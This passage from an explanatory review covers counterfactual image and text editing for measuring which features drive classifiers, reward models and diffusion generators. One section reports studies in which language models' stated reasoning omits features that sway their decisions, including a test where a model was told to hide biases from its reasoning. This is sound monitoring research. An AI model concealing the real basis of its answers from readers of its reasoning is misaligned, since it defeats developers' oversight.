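relative change = (change in second output) ÷ (change in base output).

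To check it, they built a biased smile classifier by adding 0.3 times an arched-eyebrow classifier's output to an ordinary smile classifier's output. On an example face, the relative change of the eyebrow classifier rose from 0.01 to 0.97. Because the eyebrow output was weighted by 0.3, the eyebrows contributed about 29% of the change in the biased score (0.3 × 0.97), not 97%.

The method also shows when a correlation in the data has had little effect. "Male" and "big nose" often occurred together in the training labels, but lowering one classifier's output barely changed the other's. On Waterbirds, the relative change between a waterbird classifier and a water-background classifier was 0.35 after standard training and 0.25 after the training method of Sagawa and colleagues, which focuses on the combination of bird and background with the highest error. Both figures are rough because the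 generator had trouble altering these photographs. The second classifier may also rely on a shortcut. Cohen and colleagues note that if a cow classifier and a chicken classifier both respond to beaches, their outputs will move together without either animal changing.

A search finds only one way of reaching an output. If a classifier labels an image "cow" only when it contains both a cow's shape and grass, a search that starts with a cow on grass may remove the grass and stop. This shows that the grass matters for that image, but it doesn't show that the shape is irrelevant.

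### Choosing both the feature and the output

A newer method, from Bender and Morik's *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026), searches along one feature at a time. It uses an existing network such as CLIP to convert a photograph into a list of numbers, z, and splits z into components. If the features are labeled, it rotates the axes to match them. Otherwise it uses the directions in which the photographs vary most, which may not correspond to anything a person could name.

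The program next approximates the classifier by a weighted sum, w · z, whose sign gives the class. To reverse the answer using only component k, whose direction is v, it adds

δ = −2 (w · z) / (w · v) × v.

The new score is w · z − 2 (w · z) = −(w · z), which is as far from zero as the old score, but on the other side. A diffusion model then generates the image from the altered list and from noise recovered by inverting the original photograph. The noise preserves much of the photograph's remaining detail.

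The method uses one formula instead of a step-by-step search, so it made about 64 images per second in a test where three older methods made about 0.02. But the formula reverses the answer of w · z along any component for which w · v is not exactly zero. If the classifier hardly depends on a component, w · v is close to zero and the step needed to reverse the answer is very large, which can push the image off-manifold. The size of the step is therefore better evidence of dependence than the reversed answer.

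Bender and Morik also check for adversarial changes by training a new classifier from scratch to imitate the original and counting an edit only if it reverses both classifiers' answers. In the test, the classifier had to judge the brightness of a small square, which usually matched the brightness of its background. Although the new method's main advance is its speed, only 17.5% of its edits passed, compared with 36.0% for the best of the older methods and at most 6.5% for three others. The conditions were favourable, because the experimenters had trained the network that produced z to output the brightness of the square and of the background.

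### Changes that should follow from an edit

All these methods treat any additional change as an error. Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Image Editing with Disentangled Causal Latent Space*, argue that some other features ought to change. In their example, an editor has to change the weather from sunny to rainy in a photograph of a woman in a garden. If young women appear more often in the rainy photographs of the training data, an editor that follows correlations may make her younger. But an editor that changes only the weather will never give her an umbrella, although people often carry one in the rain.

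They divide the other features according to a causal diagram. Features that the weather doesn't influence, such as age and pose, must stay as they were. Features that it does influence, such as the umbrella, should change with the probability they would have if someone had intervened on the weather. The data and the diagram usually determine only a range for this probability, so they guarantee that the edited images stay within that range. Their program adapts Stable Diffusion without retraining it and needs no label for the umbrella, but a person has to supply the diagram.

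In the terms used for the Berkeley admissions, such an edit measures the total effect of the weather, including its effect through umbrellas. An experimenter who suspects that a rain classifier responds to umbrellas instead of rain needs images that break this causal link, some with rain but no umbrella and others with an umbrella in the sun.

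## How are texts rewritten so that one feature changes?

An editor can change a word in a sentence without leaving a visible trace, but a feature such as sentiment has no fixed place in a text. To turn an enthusiastic film review into a hostile one, an editor has to replace every phrase that conveys enthusiasm while keeping the plot summary, the genre and the writer's style the same. Researchers first paid people to do this and later used language models, which are programs that produce text in response to instructions.

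### Reviews revised by hand

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired workers through Amazon's online task marketplace, Mechanical Turk, to revise 2,500 film reviews, half positive and half negative. The workers had to make the opposite label fit each review, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Two workers revised each review, earning $0.65 per revision for about five minutes' work. The researchers inspected every revision, rejected about 2% and kept one per review at random.

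Some edits were short. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" in a sports film to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic", which turned praise into sarcasm.

These edits change the sentiment, which is the intended feature, but leave possible shortcuts in place. In the original reviews, "romantic" was associated with praise and "horror" with criticism, and the workers had no reason to change either word. Their revisions therefore included negative reviews of romances and positive reviews of horror films, the two kinds of off-diagonal input.

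A linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word, scored 80.0% on the original reviews and 51.0% on the revised ones. A classifier that didn't use the edited words would give the same answer before and after the revision. Since the revision switches the correct answer to the other of two labels, that classifier would be right only on the reviews it had got wrong before, which is 20% of them. A classifier that used only the sentiment should stay near 80%. The measured score is about halfway between the two, which suggests that the classifier used both the sentiment and the unedited words rather than guessing. Some of the drop may have another cause, since a classifier that counts words can't detect sarcastic quotation marks. BERT, a neural network already trained on a large body of other text, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%.

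Kaushik and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the shortcut was known. Each input was a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the classifier had to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A network that saw only the hypothesis labelled 69.0% of the original pairs correctly, even though the correct label depends on both sentences. Workers then rewrote each premise twice, once for each of the other two labels, and left the hypothesis unchanged. Since the network saw the same hypothesis each time, it gave the same answer for the original pair and both new ones. If that answer was right for the original pair, it was wrong for both new pairs, and if it was wrong for the original, it was right for exactly one new pair. The network's accuracy on the new pairs should therefore be (100 − 69) ÷ 2 = 15.5%, and the measured accuracy was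 15.4%.

Workers told to avoid unnecessary changes can still revise the same review in many ways. Kaushik and colleagues compared the positions that two workers had edited in the same review and found an average overlap of 25.5%, falling from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest. BERT also learned to tell revised reviews from original ones with 77.3% accuracy, although both sets were balanced between positive and negative. It may have relied on traces of the editing or on unusual combinations, such as praise for a horror film.

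### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, argue that the people who built a dataset should edit it, because they know best what it should test. They and other specialists edited test examples from ten datasets, usually so that the correct answer changed. Each original example and its edited versions form a contrast set. Most edits took one to three minutes. The editors didn't look at any classifier's answers while they worked, because that would have steered them towards that classifier's weaknesses.

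One of the ten tasks was to work out which words in a sentence belong together. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, the phrase belongs to "demanded". The program for this task scored 95.7% on a standard test. Gardner and colleagues also measured its consistency, the share of contrast sets in which it answered correctly for the original and every rewritten version. Its consistency was 17.3%, while a program that ignored the end of the sentence would score zero. The program apparently relied mostly on whether "demanded" or "talks" more often goes with "with".

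| Task | Score on original test | Score on edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Questions about numbers in a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Whether a sentence fits two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Which words belong together | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

To check whether editing had made the examples harder, members of the team answered questions that others had edited. They scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones. On a test of whom or what a passage refers to, their score fell from 95.2 to 88.4, and the program's fell by 15.1 points. Harder or less clear questions may therefore explain part of the program's drop.

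These edits can reveal reliance on a shortcut that nobody has named, because the editor changes the intended feature and leaves everything else, including cues that no one has noticed. But a failure doesn't identify the cue responsible, and a success proves little because no one can write every possible edit. For this reason, Gardner and colleagues describe contrast sets as having only negative predictive power.

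### Restaurant reviews edited one aspect at a time

To learn how much each feature matters, an experimenter needs edits that change one feature at a time. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked workers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews. Each edit had to make the opinion of one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive or negative, or remove it, and keep the rest. "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people then judged each aspect of each text, and five people rated the whole text from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

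The star ratings give a measure that most datasets lack, the effect of each feature on human readers. The same pairs of texts then give its effect on a classifier trained to predict the stars. These are the average changes when an aspect went from negative to positive:

| Aspect | Change in people's rating | Change in BERT's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
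| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The order is the same in both columns, and Abraham and colleagues consider them well aligned. But service affected BERT's rating about 45% more than it affected people's, and ambiance 37% more.

The checks covered only the four named aspects, so they could miss changes to anything else. At least one printed pair changes the reviewer's general opinion of the visit, from "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" to "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" By majority vote, the ambiance went from negative to unstated, and the rating rose from one star to five, so the pair counts towards the effect of ambiance. Ratings also varied with who did the editing. In 176 cases two workers had the same review and the same goal, and most of their versions ended up within one star of each other. An average over hundreds of pairs can tolerate that much variation, but one star is as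 large as the whole effect of service, so a single pair is weak evidence.

Abraham and colleagues used the edited reviews to test methods that estimate a feature's effect without edited texts. Almost all of these methods did worse than simply finding a different real review with the desired combination of aspects and taking the difference between the classifier's scores for the two reviews. This simple method works only because some real reviews praise the food but complain about the waiter.

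### Language models as editors

Wu and colleagues released Polyjuice, an early general-purpose program for this work, in 2021. According to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), they made it by training GPT-2, an early language model, on existing collections of edited texts. The user can choose a kind of change, such as negation, deletion or reordering, and can blank out the words to replace. When *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) compared Polyjuice with another method, some of Polyjuice's sentences still contained the markers for the blanks, which the experimenters had to delete.

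Polyjuice generates variations of a text without reference to any classifier. To explain a particular classifier, a user keeps the variations that change its prediction most. These are good for finding weaknesses, but averaging over them would overstate a feature's effect, because the user has discarded the variations that barely changed the prediction.

Later language models can follow instructions in ordinary language. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023), Gat, Calderon and colleagues prompt a model to change a named feature while holding others fixed. They use a causal diagram to choose which features to hold fixed. These include common causes of the named feature and the rest of the text. Features through which the change acts are also held fixed to measure the direct effect, but are allowed to vary to measure the total effect.

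They also propose that any explanation should at least be order-faithful, meaning that if it ranks one feature's effect above another's, the true effect is also larger. The plain difference can fail this standard. Suppose the cow classifier from earlier, which responded only to grass, also adds 0.1 to its output for a fence, and fences are unrelated to cows and grass. The plain difference is still 0.54 for the cow's shape and only 0.1 for the fence, so it ranks the shape above the fence even though the shape has no effect.

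Gat and colleagues prove that approximate counterfactuals always meet the standard and that methods using only the observed data can fail it. The proof for approximate counterfactuals relies on the edited texts having, on average, the score that a true intervention would produce. A language model that corrects the spelling while it changes the sentiment breaks this condition.

Running a language model for every explanation is also slow. Gat and colleagues instead train a smaller network to find real texts that match the desired version, using the language model's edits as training examples. Matching is up to 1,000 times faster. In their tests on the restaurant reviews, their method did better than the other matching methods, and averaging over several matches or edits improved every method.

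### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, found a way to use imperfect rewrites. They study reward models, which are networks that score the quality of a response to a prompt. Developers use these scores to train language models. For a prompt x and a response y, the score is R(x, y). The variable W is 1 if the response has the feature of interest and 0 if not, and Re(y, w) is the response after a language model has rewritten it to set W to w.

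The obvious estimate compares the original with its rewrite. For a response that has the feature, that is R(x, y) − R(x, Re(y, 0)). But only one of these two texts has been through the language model, so the difference includes every habit of the rewriter. Reber and colleagues instead rewrite the rewrite, which restores the feature, and compare the two rewritten texts:

if W = 1: R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))

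if W = 0: R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

The average of the first line is the feature's effect on responses that have it, and the average of the second is its effect on responses that lack it. The overall average effect is the mean of these two, weighted by the number of responses in each group.

In their example, the feature is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't matter to a reward model. The original review starts with "It", is full of typing errors and scores −7.6. The language model, asked to change only the opening, starts the review with "Great" but also corrects the errors, and the score rises to −5.6. The second rewrite restores "It" but not the errors, and the score stays at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes the effect of starting with a vowel appear to be −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, while comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 −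 (−5.6) = 0.

The error in the one-rewrite estimate depends on how the features occur together in the data. Suppose that half of the reviews start with a vowel, that only those reviews contain typos, that the typos lower the score by 2 points, and that the rewriter always corrects them.

| Estimate | Reviews starting with a vowel | Other reviews | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | | | −2 |
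| One rewrite | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Two rewrites | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One rewrite removes only half of the confounding here. If both groups had the same errors, their one-rewrite estimates would be −2 and +2, and the average would be correct.

The method depends on two assumptions. A response has the feature W, other features Z that rewriting never touches, such as the topic, and features ξ that it may change, such as the spelling. The first assumption is that the new values of ξ come from the same probability distribution whichever way the rewriter changes W. The second is that the score is a sum in which ξ has its own term:

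R = R₁(x, W, Z) + R₂(x, ξ).

Write ξ′ for the value after the first rewrite and ξ″ for the value after the second. For a response that started with the feature, the double-rewrite difference is

[R₁(x, 1, Z) + R₂(x, ξ″)] − [R₁(x, 0, Z) + R₂(x, ξ′)].

Since ξ′ and ξ″ have the same distribution, the two R₂ terms cancel on average. This leaves R₁(x, 1, Z) − R₁(x, 0, Z), the difference that a perfect edit would give. The estimate for a single response may still have an error, but the average over many responses approaches the true effect.

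### Typing errors, length and reward models

Reber and colleagues tested the method in cases where they knew the answer or could guess it closely, using GPT-4o to rewrite the texts. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, or roughly an eighth of a cent per rewrite. Kaushik and colleagues paid 65 cents per revision. In the first test, Reber and colleagues took reviews that started with a vowel and added typing errors to a growing share of their words. As the errors increased, the plain difference and the one-rewrite estimate became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

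The second test measured how much a review's length affects the output of a sentiment classifier, which was used in place of a reward model. The effect should be close to zero. Reber and colleagues selected about 9,000 film reviews so that length and sentiment were more and more closely correlated. At first 50% of the positive reviews were long. By the last step all of them were long and all the negative ones were short, so the two features were completely confounded. As the correlation increased, the plain difference changed greatly, the one-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate hardly moved.

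They then turned to leading reward models, for which nobody knows the true effects. Researchers had reported that such models favour long answers, a tendency known as length bias. The plain difference gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did. In one example, GPT-4o lengthened a carelessly typed answer about the history of shooting games, and the score rose by 0.038. GPT-4o then shortened the longer version again, and the longer version scored only 0.007 more than the shortened one. Reber and colleagues conclude that length bias may be mainly an artifact of using the plain difference. One model designed to reduce length bias improved less on an earlier model than the plain difference suggests, and the change may have made it penalise complexity.

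### When the changes do not cancel

Suppose the rewriter adds a polite phrase whenever it makes a text positive but not when it makes one negative, and the phrase raises the score by 0.5 points. The double-rewrite estimate of the effect of sentiment is then 0.5 points too high, however many texts are used, because the phrase is in the positive version of every pair. Reber and colleagues suggest checking for errors that don't cancel by varying the correlations in the data and seeing whether the estimate changes. This check would miss the polite phrase, because the error is 0.5 points at every correlation. Testing the rewriter on a feature whose true effect is known, such as the opening vowel, would reveal a similar error.

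This doubt applies to the length result. To lengthen an answer, GPT-4o has to add something, which may be a useful example or padding, and it doesn't add the same thing when it shortens one. The result therefore measures the effect of length as GPT-4o changes it. If its additions are mostly padding that lowers reward model scores, the estimate will be too low for the longer answers that people write.

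Cancellation also fails if the second assumption is false. Suppose a reward model deducts 2 points for typing errors in formal answers and nothing in casual ones. Formality is then worth 2 points less in answers with errors than in clean ones. Both rewritten texts are clean, so the method measures the effect of formality in clean text, which differs from its effect in original answers that contain errors.

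Rewriting can also bias the estimate if its changes accumulate. Suppose each rewrite adds 0.3 points of polish, so that a text rewritten twice gains 0.6 points and a text rewritten once gains 0.3. The estimate is then 0.3 too high for responses that started with the feature and 0.3 too low for those that started without it. If there are equal numbers of each, these errors cancel in the overall average, but both group averages are still wrong.

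Some texts don't express the feature at all, so a rewrite has nothing to reverse. One response in Reber and colleagues' data neutrally asks whether the user wants to fold clothes to the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites for sentiment, the clothes were "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". The researchers read samples to look for such cases and use only datasets in which the feature makes sense throughout. They present their two assumptions as sufficient conditions, which show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer, but not that they usually do.

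### Features missing from a model's stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning to monitor the models. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in the reasoning and answers of five models. The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6 in most cases. Someone who reads only the reasoning may therefore miss a feature that changes the answer.

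Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such features. They tested seven models from 2025 on decisions about job interviews, loans and university admissions. For each task, a language model reads 30 applications and proposes features that might affect the decision. Like the editors of contrast sets, it doesn't see the tested model's answers. It also writes instructions for adding and removing each feature, which a program uses to make two versions of every application. Another language model discards a feature if the two versions also differ in other ways. This eliminated 42% of the proposed features.

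The tested model then decides on both versions of each text. The effect of the feature is (n₊ − n₋) ÷ n, where n is the number of pairs, n₊ is the number in which the model accepts only the version with the feature, and n₋ is the number in which it accepts only the version without it. A statistical test checks whether n₊ and n₋ differ by more than chance would explain, and its threshold is stricter when there are more features. A language model then reads the reasoning for the pairs in which the decision flipped. The feature counts as omitted if the reasoning mentions it in at most 30% of those pairs.

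On 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 92 decisions. It cited religion in its reasoning in 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debt as decisive in one version but decided that good credit outweighed the debt in the other.

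In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names or affiliations, the opposite of what Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers in 2004. The effects were about 3 to 5 points. The search also found features that earlier researchers had not tested by hand. QwQ-32B preferred Spanish-speaking applicants for a job whose description mentioned no language, and two Gemma models approved more loans when the application had a formal tone.

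To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain features and to hide this in its reasoning. The method detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases and got the direction right each time. The evidence is weaker for the untampered models, because a third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, although each passed the stricter test on pairs. Both versions of an application are rewrites, so unintended changes common to both should mostly cancel, as they do in double rewriting, but changes that differ between the versions remain unless the language-model judge catches them. Some rewrites also described improbable applicants, such as a Hindu named Miguel Garcia.

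The method can find only features that the first language model proposes. It also counts a feature as cited, not omitted, if the argument mentions it at all, even to say that it is irrelevant. In loan cases, Grok 4.1 Fast, which had the fewest omitted features, often called the applicant's background irrelevant to the decision. If the decision changed with the background anyway, the reasoning was misleading, but the method would not report it.

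## Can a generator trained on confounded data separate the features?

When a caption edit changed a woman into a lifeguard, LANCE's editing model also made her muscular, because those features went together in its training data. Any generator trained on confounded data can make the same mistake. Experimenters construct off-diagonal inputs because the data contain few or none, but a generator trained on the same data was trained on no more of them than the classifier was.

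When features A and B always agree, the data do not determine what A looks like without B. The probability of an image x in such data is

p(x) = P(both) · p(x | both) + P(neither) · p(x | neither) + 0 · p(x | A without B) + 0 · p(x | B without A).

The last two terms are zero whatever a generator produces for them, so two generators can produce completely different images for A without B and fit the data equally well. Given a prompt for a cow without grass, one might produce a cow on sand and the other a camel, and more data of the same kind wouldn't make either a better fit. There is even less reason to expect a cow on sand from a generator that takes no prompts and only imitates its training images, because a perfect imitation would never include one. If a generator does separate the features, the separation must come from tendencies built into the network and its training, from other data,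 or from a person's guidance.

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show how unpredictable the built-in tendencies can be in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* They trained diffusion models to draw an arrow at a requested angle, using every whole degree from 45° to 315°, and then requested the missing angles. Ten models that differed only in random seed all drew the training angles correctly. On the missing angles, four models had average errors below 2° and three had errors of 8° to 15°. The other three went badly wrong near 0°, the angle furthest from the training range, with errors above 30°. The type of network also mattered. A U-Net, an older design, drew 11.2% of the missing angles correctly, compared with an average of 68.0% for a transformer of about the same size. The experiment tested missing values of one feature, not missing combinations of two, but in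 both cases the training data do not determine what the model should draw.

### Edit directions that change two features

A common way to edit faces is to move their latent codes in a chosen direction. An experimenter fits a flat boundary between the codes of smiling and unsmiling faces, and then moves a face's code at right angles to that boundary:

edited image = G(z ± αn).

Here G is the generator, z is the face's code, n is the direction and α is the distance. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification* that moving along n also changes correlated features. If most smiling faces in the data are women's and most unsmiling ones are men's, adding a smile also makes a man's face more feminine.

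They prove this for a simplified model in which one part of the code depends on the smile and another on gender. The boundary uses both parts whenever smile and gender match in more than half of the training faces, because gender then helps to predict the smile. A procedure that looks for the best prediction therefore gives gender some weight, which is shortcut learning inside the editor. If the features always matched and both parts of the code were equally noisy, the two parts would be interchangeable in the equations and receive equal weight, so the "smile" direction would equally be a gender direction.

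To isolate gender, Zhang and colleagues fit two boundaries with different penalties on large weights. The resulting directions include gender to different degrees. If one is "smile + 0.3 gender" and the other is "smile + 0.6 gender", subtracting the first from the second leaves only gender. The program can then change the gender of each training face while keeping its smile, and train a classifier to ignore the difference.

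Someone still has to decide how much of one direction to subtract from the other. Zhang and colleagues tried 11 ratios on 100 training images, editing each image both ways, and used CLIP to check whether the smile had stayed the same. At the best ratio, CLIP gave the expected smile label for 84.5% of the edited images. The other 15.5% include both unwanted changes and CLIP's mistakes. Using CLIP adds outside information, because it was trained on other images. Zhang and colleagues point out that some extra information is unavoidable, citing an earlier proof that labels for the target feature alone cannot guarantee a fair classifier. A person could judge a few images in place of CLIP.

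Their training data also contained exceptions, since 10% of the 20,000 faces had the less common combinations of smile and gender. With these exceptions, accuracy on the worst combination rose from 70.1% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The proof that a suitable subtraction exists doesn't cover features that always match. In the equally noisy case above, the two directions would be the same, so subtracting them could never remove the smile while leaving gender. The evidence beyond faces is also doubtful, because all 21 figures reported for a dataset of dogs and cats are identical to figures in another table about faces, which suggests a copying error.

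### Learning from the exceptions

*Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) relies on exceptions more directly. Suppose that nearly all the 7s in a set of handwritten digits are red. The paper's method, CONIC, trains a network to turn the few 7s of other colours into red 7s. A second network has to turn the result back into the original, which makes the first less likely to discard the rest of the image. CONIC also uses two more networks, trained in advance on labelled features, to penalise the first network if the colour stays the same or the digit changes. Since the first network has learned to change the colour and keep the digit, it can also turn a blue 4 into a red 4.

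They tested several generators on digits whose colours or textures matched the label about 95% of the time, and on photographs of celebrities, where only about 4% of the men were blond. They added each generator's images to the training data, then tested the classifier on digits with freely mixed features or on blond men. The table gives the classifier's accuracy.

| Source of added images | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Textured digits and backgrounds | Blond men |
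|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 43.3 | 28.3 | 70.6 |
| Generator that takes labels as requests | 41.9 | 30.7 | 17.5 | 71.0 |
| Sauer and Geiger's three networks | 42.2 | 47.5 | 43.8 | 69.3 |
| CONIC | 65.6 | 92.4 | 77.7 | 79.6 |

Adding images from the generator that takes labels as input made the classifier less accurate on all three sets of digits, so a generator trained on confounded data can do harm. Sauer and Geiger's method did much better than plain training on the textured digits, where the confounded features were close to the ones its design separates. It did worse on the first set, where stroke thickness also varied with the digit. CONIC improved on plain training on all three sets, though the results in the last column are less certain because plain training's accuracy varied by about 7 points between runs.

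If every 7 were red, CONIC would have no 7s of other colours to convert. Its two checking networks would also fail, since a network trained to recognise colour could do so by recognising the digit. Reddy and colleagues describe CONIC as working at about 95% confounding, but at 100% it would have no examples of the features occurring separately to learn from.

### New combinations from a partly trained generator

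At 100% confounding, only the generator's built-in tendencies can separate the features. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on completely confounded images of coloured shapes and of faces from two collections, UTKFace and CelebA. Some of the models drew combinations that were missing from the training data, such as green hearts among the shapes and girls among the faces.

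To count the new combinations, they trained a nearly perfect classifier on the full collection of shapes, with every combination included, and applied it to drawings from different points in the generator's training. They distinguish three intervals. During burn-in, the classifier detects many new combinations, but the drawings don't yet resemble the data. In the originative interval, there are fewer new combinations and the drawings look right. In the exact interval, the generator imitates the data almost perfectly and the new combinations largely disappear.

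The high count during burn-in may mean very little. The shapes have four features with three values each, which makes 81 combinations, and the confounded training data contain only three. A classifier that labelled each feature of a shapeless blob at random would produce a new combination 96% of the time (78 out of 81). The originative interval is more interesting because the drawings are recognisable, but Scimeca and colleagues made this count only for the shapes, not the faces.

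Research on how diffusion models learn suggests why such an interval might exist. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) explains that a diffusion model that minimised its training loss perfectly would only reproduce its training images, but that even very large models go through a stage of making new images first. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) reports that models learn short-range patterns before long-range ones. On artificial data with layered rules, models trained on a moderate number of examples got the local details right but not the overall structure. A heart's colour is visible at every point, but recognising its shape requires the whole outline. The connection between colour and shape may therefore be among the last things a model learns, and until then the model would combine them freely.

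This would make the new combinations a by-product of incomplete training, so the experimenter has to stop training at the right time. The classifier that identified the three intervals can't be used for this in practice, because training it requires the missing images. Scimeca and colleagues instead suggest monitoring the classifiers trained with the generated images, and stopping the generator's training when those classifiers disagree most while losing the least accuracy.

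### Training classifiers to disagree

The generated images have no labels, so Scimeca and colleagues used them as Lee and colleagues had used unlabelled data, to make classifiers disagree. They trained 100 networks together to minimise

total loss = classification loss + γ × diversity loss.

The classification loss is low when the networks label the real, confounded images correctly. The diversity loss is low when their outputs differ on 3,000 generated images. γ sets the weight of the diversity loss. In principle, some networks should keep using colour while others learn to use shape or size, which fit the real images just as well. The experimenters tried five measures of disagreement, including the one from Lee and colleagues.

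They then tested each network on real off-diagonal images and recorded which feature best predicted its answers. Without the diversity loss, all 100 networks followed colour on the shapes, ethnicity on UTKFace and pale skin on CelebA. The table shows the largest share of networks that stopped following the shortcut under any of the five measures. The accuracy figures are for new confounded images, averaged over the networks trained on generated images.

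| Dataset | Shortcut | Stopped following it, generated images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Stopped following it, real off-diagonal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | Colour | 11% | 100% | 79% | 16% |
| UTKFace | Ethnicity | 23% | 92% | 82% | 38% |
| CelebA | Pale skin | 9% | 86% | 65% | 14% |

The abstract describes the method as "sufficient to remove dependence on shortcut cues", but the results are much weaker. Even in the best case, 77% of the networks still followed the shortcut more than any other feature, and the rest may still have used it to some extent. On the CelebA task, accuracy fell to 65%, when guessing would give 50%, so some networks may have stopped working. The test could count such a network as a success, because a network that answers at random will appear to follow the other feature more than the shortcut about half the time.

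Averaged over the networks, accuracy on the features other than the shortcut rose by 3 to 8 percentage points on the shapes, 3 to 5 on UTKFace and 0.5 to 2 on CelebA. The generator doesn't fully explain the small effect, since even real off-diagonal images shifted only a minority of the networks away from the shortcut. Rewarding networks for disagreeing doesn't determine which feature they use instead.

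Scimeca and colleagues also claim in the abstract that the method needs no additional supervised signals. However, they chose γ by training networks to disagree on real images with decorrelated features and measuring the result on more such images. Someone with only confounded data couldn't do this, so the experiments don't show how well the method works without outside data.

An earlier workshop version, *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023), reported larger shifts but also a larger loss of accuracy. As many as 25% of the networks stopped following colour, with an average accuracy of 62% in those cases. For faces, as many as 46% stopped following ethnicity, with an average accuracy of 59%, only 9 points better than guessing. This version also concludes that diffusion models represent features independently even when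 the features always occur together. The new combinations are weak evidence for that, since a model that has not yet learned that the features occur together would produce them too. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) describes the separation of features inside diffusion models as still not fully understood.

### How many combinations does a generator need to see?

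Newer experiments train diffusion models on data with some combinations missing and then prompt them for the missing combinations. Sethi and colleagues did this with four shapes and eight colours, varying the number of combinations in the training data and the number of images of each. Training on many combinations with few images of each gave better results than training on few combinations with many images of each.

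Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, found a similar pattern in rendered scenes with several objects. They arranged two features with ten values each in a grid of 100 combinations and removed up to eight of its ten diagonals from the training data. Every value still appeared, and the number of images stayed about the same. The more diagonals they removed, the worse the models did on the missing combinations. Combining the colours of two objects was easiest, followed by colour with number of objects, then colour with position.

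With eight diagonals removed, each value still appears with two partners. Removing a ninth would leave each value with one partner, which is complete confounding, but Jeong and colleagues did not test this. Their models also received the values of both features with every image. These labels help a model learn what "red" means if red objects come in different numbers, but not if every group of three objects is red and no other group is, because "red" and "three" then label exactly the same images.

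Some earlier results were more encouraging. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* mentions a 2024 study in which the ability to combine features of a single object appeared suddenly during training. Jeong and colleagues note that such studies mostly used single objects and continuous values, such as the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, which allow many combinations. For someone who can still collect data, the newer experiments suggest looking for many kinds of exceptions instead of adding more ordinary images.

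### Marking what to change and what to keep

When no exceptions are available, a person can tell the generator which parts of an image to change. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) applies this to chest X-rays. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around a lung and makes the lung collapse. Doctors treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so a classifier can detect the drain instead of the disease, which is dangerous for patients who have a collapsed lung but no drain yet. In the paper's dataset, only 1% of the X-rays show a drain without a collapsed lung.

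Pérez-García and colleagues first tried LANCE's way of editing, with prompts written by hand. Their diffusion model was trained on 487,680 chest X-rays and their reports or lists of findings. They gave it an X-ray with a collapsed lung and a drain, and the prompt "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a standard phrase for a normal X-ray. The model removed both the collapsed lung and the drain. They attribute this to the correlation between diseases and medical devices in the training data. The editor had no mask to protect the drain, so the prompt could affect the whole image. The model also reduced the contrast and blurred some of the anatomy, possibly because the X-rays came from a hospital collection it had not seen and it made them look more like its training images.

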